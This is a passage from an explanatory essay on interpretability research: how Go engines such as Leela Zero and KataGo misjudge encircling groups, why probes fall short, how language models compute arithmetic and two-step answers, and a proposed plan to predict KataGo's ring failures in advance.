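A smaller finding in the same study does meet the standard for success, because Du predicted a harmless mistake from the network's settings before observing it. The value of passing depends on the whole board, so no single point is the natural place to store it. Du worked out from the settings of the final layers that Leela Zero stores this value mostly along the top edge, and that activity in the third row from the bottom also affects it. Du predicted from this that good moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass. This would be a mistake, since turning a Go board around doesn't change the game. To test this, Du built an artificial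 position with good moves in that row, along with three equivalent versions facing other ways. The network gave passing two to three times as much probability in the first position as in the others.

### The unfinished search for liberty counting

Nobody seems to have done the same for rings. Du suggested that working out how Leela Zero counts liberties might explain the ring attack. Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh made a preliminary study of how Leela Zero rescues a group with one liberty left, but Du's account gives no results.

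Wu replied to Du that liberties would be a hard place to start. Strong players care less about the number of liberties than about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a preparatory move. The number of moves can also depend on the purpose of the capture, so a network probably tracks several related quantities.

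Wu recommended looking for eyes instead. A network needs to count eyes only up to two, since two are enough to keep a group alive. If KataGo passed a partial eye count around a ring and added it again on each lap, it would rate the group as certainly alive. Wu reports that, in his own experiments, Go networks misjudge eyes in the same way as liberties. This explanation fits the games KataGo loses, whereas the rule of thumb for false eyes does not, because it makes a living ring look dead.

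KataGo's inputs also give some reason to suspect that the network misjudges eyes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, lists liberty counts as inputs only for stones with one, two or three liberties. The network has to work out larger counts itself, so it could still overcount them. But a doomed ring usually drops to three liberties, then two, then one before it is captured, and KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An exact count of three apparently isn't enough to trigger that collapse, which would make sense if the network also misread the ring as having two eyes.

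### Why a probe isn't enough

A probe is a small program trained to read some fact from a network's activations. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) applied probes to two Go networks, using 10,000 games with human commentary. To some extent, the probes could predict from the activations when a commentator would use terms such as "atari", which describes a group with one liberty left. The add-on that Ju and colleagues trained to predict ladders was also a probe. It showed that ResTNet's activations contain information about ladders, but ResTNet may not use that information to choose its moves.

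There are two reasons to be cautious about probe results. The positions of all the stones determine whether a ring is closed, so a powerful enough probe could compute this itself from a network that had only stored the positions. And even if the network has computed whether the ring is closed, its later layers may not use that information.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. Nagar and Tan trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe, then showed them boards that can't arise in a legal game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, yet the models played on as usual. This is hardly a mistake, since no move is right on an impossible board, but it shows that probes can read a distinction perfectly even when it has no visible effect on play.

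They also tested what the models do use. They made 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, ran a model on one board and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, up from 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board changed the move in only 12 cases, so the replacement wasn't just disrupting the model. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 left its play unchanged.

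A probe for closed rings would probably work well on KataGo, since M4 and K15 already differ between closed and broken rings. But KataGo misjudges the closed ring anyway, so a high probe score would not indicate whether the ring was safe from attack.

### Many narrow rules instead of one procedure

Researchers have come closer to a full explanation in simpler settings. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models solve short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of them, did most of the computation. Each neuron is a single unit whose activation rises when it detects a certain pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as an even first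 number. The model gives the right answer, 158, because many such neurons each raise that answer's score a little.

About 91% of the important neurons fitted a recognizable rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. The network still got many of those sums right, partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

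This mechanism suggests that the model will fail when its rules give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more matching neurons, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less, so a shortage of rules wasn't the problem. However, the researchers compared only averages, for sums whose outcomes they already knew. Predicting failures would mean calculating the support for thousands of new sums and listing in advance the ones the model should get wrong.

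Using only a sum and its answer, the researchers could predict which neurons to switch off to make the model fail. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This confirms that the model depends on the rules, but it doesn't show that the researchers could find the mistakes the model makes without intervention.

A similar project on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also found a collection of narrow rules. One neuron was active when a player had just taken the square A4 and the next two squares in the row were occupied. It then marked those two squares and the one after them as the opponent's. The rule didn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it gave the wrong answer when one of the two squares belonged to the player. Knowing the rule therefore made it possible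 to predict a particular internal error, although later layers corrected it. The model's final move is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers suggested that those errors might come from rare positions that the rules don't cover, but left this for later work.

Narrow rules therefore don't always lead to serious failures. What matters is whether they leave gaps that an opponent can reach.

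In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a more organized method. One pathway estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. If the first pathway can fail while the second works, some wrong answers should be off by exactly ten. That would be easy to check on new sums, but the researchers were explaining a correct answer and didn't use the mechanism to predict wrong ones.

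Their method uses cross-layer transcoders, which describe the network's computation using a small number of learned features. Because this description is only an approximation, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* trains transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tests whether they recover a mechanism researchers had already worked out by other means.

### When the second step starts too late

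The clearest proposed mechanism for an integration failure comes from research on two-step questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono without writing anything in between. The researchers fed activations from each layer into a prompt designed to make the model name the person those activations represented. Lennon typically appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", and Ono appeared in later layers, at the end of the question.

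Different layers of a model hold different knowledge. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name have already run. This would explain how a model can answer each half of the question separately but fail when the two are combined.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that models got wrong even though they answered both halves correctly. They copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so the information passed through those layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position they copied. Writing down the first step has a similar effect, because the name from that step then enters the model again at the first layer.

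The intervention supports the explanation, but the percentages come from a lenient count. A correction counted if any pair of layers produced it, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may be luck. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the middle person first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in two of the six models, the middle person appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

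The mechanism implies that some facts should work as the first step of a question but fail as the second, because the model can recall them only in its early layers. Researchers could test this by finding the last layer at which a model can recall each fact and the layer at which each middle person appears, then predicting which new combinations will fail. Biran and colleagues started with known failures and looked for a way to correct them, so they did not test this prediction.

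Anthropic's researchers also traced how a model answered a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used the middle step, but it explains a success and doesn't identify the questions on which that step would fail.

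### Are the pieces fractured?

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when a network stores what should be one idea as several unconnected pieces, and entangled when ideas that should be separate interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some were trained by the usual method, and others evolved over many generations as people picked the images they liked. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one setting could open or close the mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense, although its original output was just as good.

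If Go networks are fractured in this way, they might learn about rings in one place or shape without learning about rings in general. That would fit the repeated failure of ring training. Du reports that Leela Zero has a separate channel for ladders running in each of the four diagonal directions, which gives this idea some support.

But training a network to draw one picture doesn't reward it for learning how a skull's parts could move, whereas a Go engine trains on millions of different positions. The evolved networks are also an unusual comparison because people chose them step by step. Anthropic's trace is evidence against the broadest version of the hypothesis, since some of the features that add 6 and 9 were also active in quite different text, such as citations where the model was predicting the year. The hypothesis would be more useful here if someone could measure fracturing in a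 network and show that it predicts which kinds of ring the network will evaluate incorrectly.

### From a suspicious channel to a predicted failure

Combining behavioural tests with interventions could turn the KataGo finding into a prediction. The researchers would start with many minimal pairs covering rings that vary in size, number of liberties and number of eyes. They would also need ring-free pairs in which a small edit changes who is winning. KataGo has about 10,000 combinations of layer and channel, so some will differ by chance. To account for this, the researchers should pick out suspicious channels using half the pairs and check them on the rest.

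Next, they would patch those channels in both directions. Activations from a broken ring should correct KataGo's evaluation of a closed ring, and activations from a closed ring should cause the mistake on a broken one. Activations from unrelated positions should have neither effect.

Researchers would also have to patch more than one layer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that the attention most responsible for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, moved to deeper layers as the skill level rose, even though the network's weights stayed the same. A computation found at layer 26 under one set of conditions might be in a different layer under another.

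The last step is to write down what each suspected rule predicts for positions that nobody has tried:

| Suspected rule | Doomed rings that KataGo should rate as safe |
|---|---|
| It counts liberties again on each lap | Medium-sized rings more than very large ones, because a total can go around them more often |
| It counts partial eyes again on each lap | Rings with at least part of an eye, but not rings with none |
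| It treats any large closed ring as safe | All of them, whatever their size, liberties or eyes |

Suppose the researchers use the eye rule to label 100 new positions dangerous and 100 similar ones harmless, and KataGo then misjudges 80 of the first set and five of the second. They would have predicted a class of failures, and they could design training positions to cover the rule's mistakes instead of waiting for the next adversary to find them.

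All this still starts from knowing that rings cause trouble. To find an unknown weakness, researchers could pick a channel they understand, such as one that tracks eyes, and have a program search for positions that push its value far above the usual range. A ring that made KataGo count the same eye several times should stand out, even if no one had thought to test rings. The search wouldn't need any games against KataGo, but a Go expert would have to check whether the positions it found could arise in play and whether KataGo had evaluated them wrongly.
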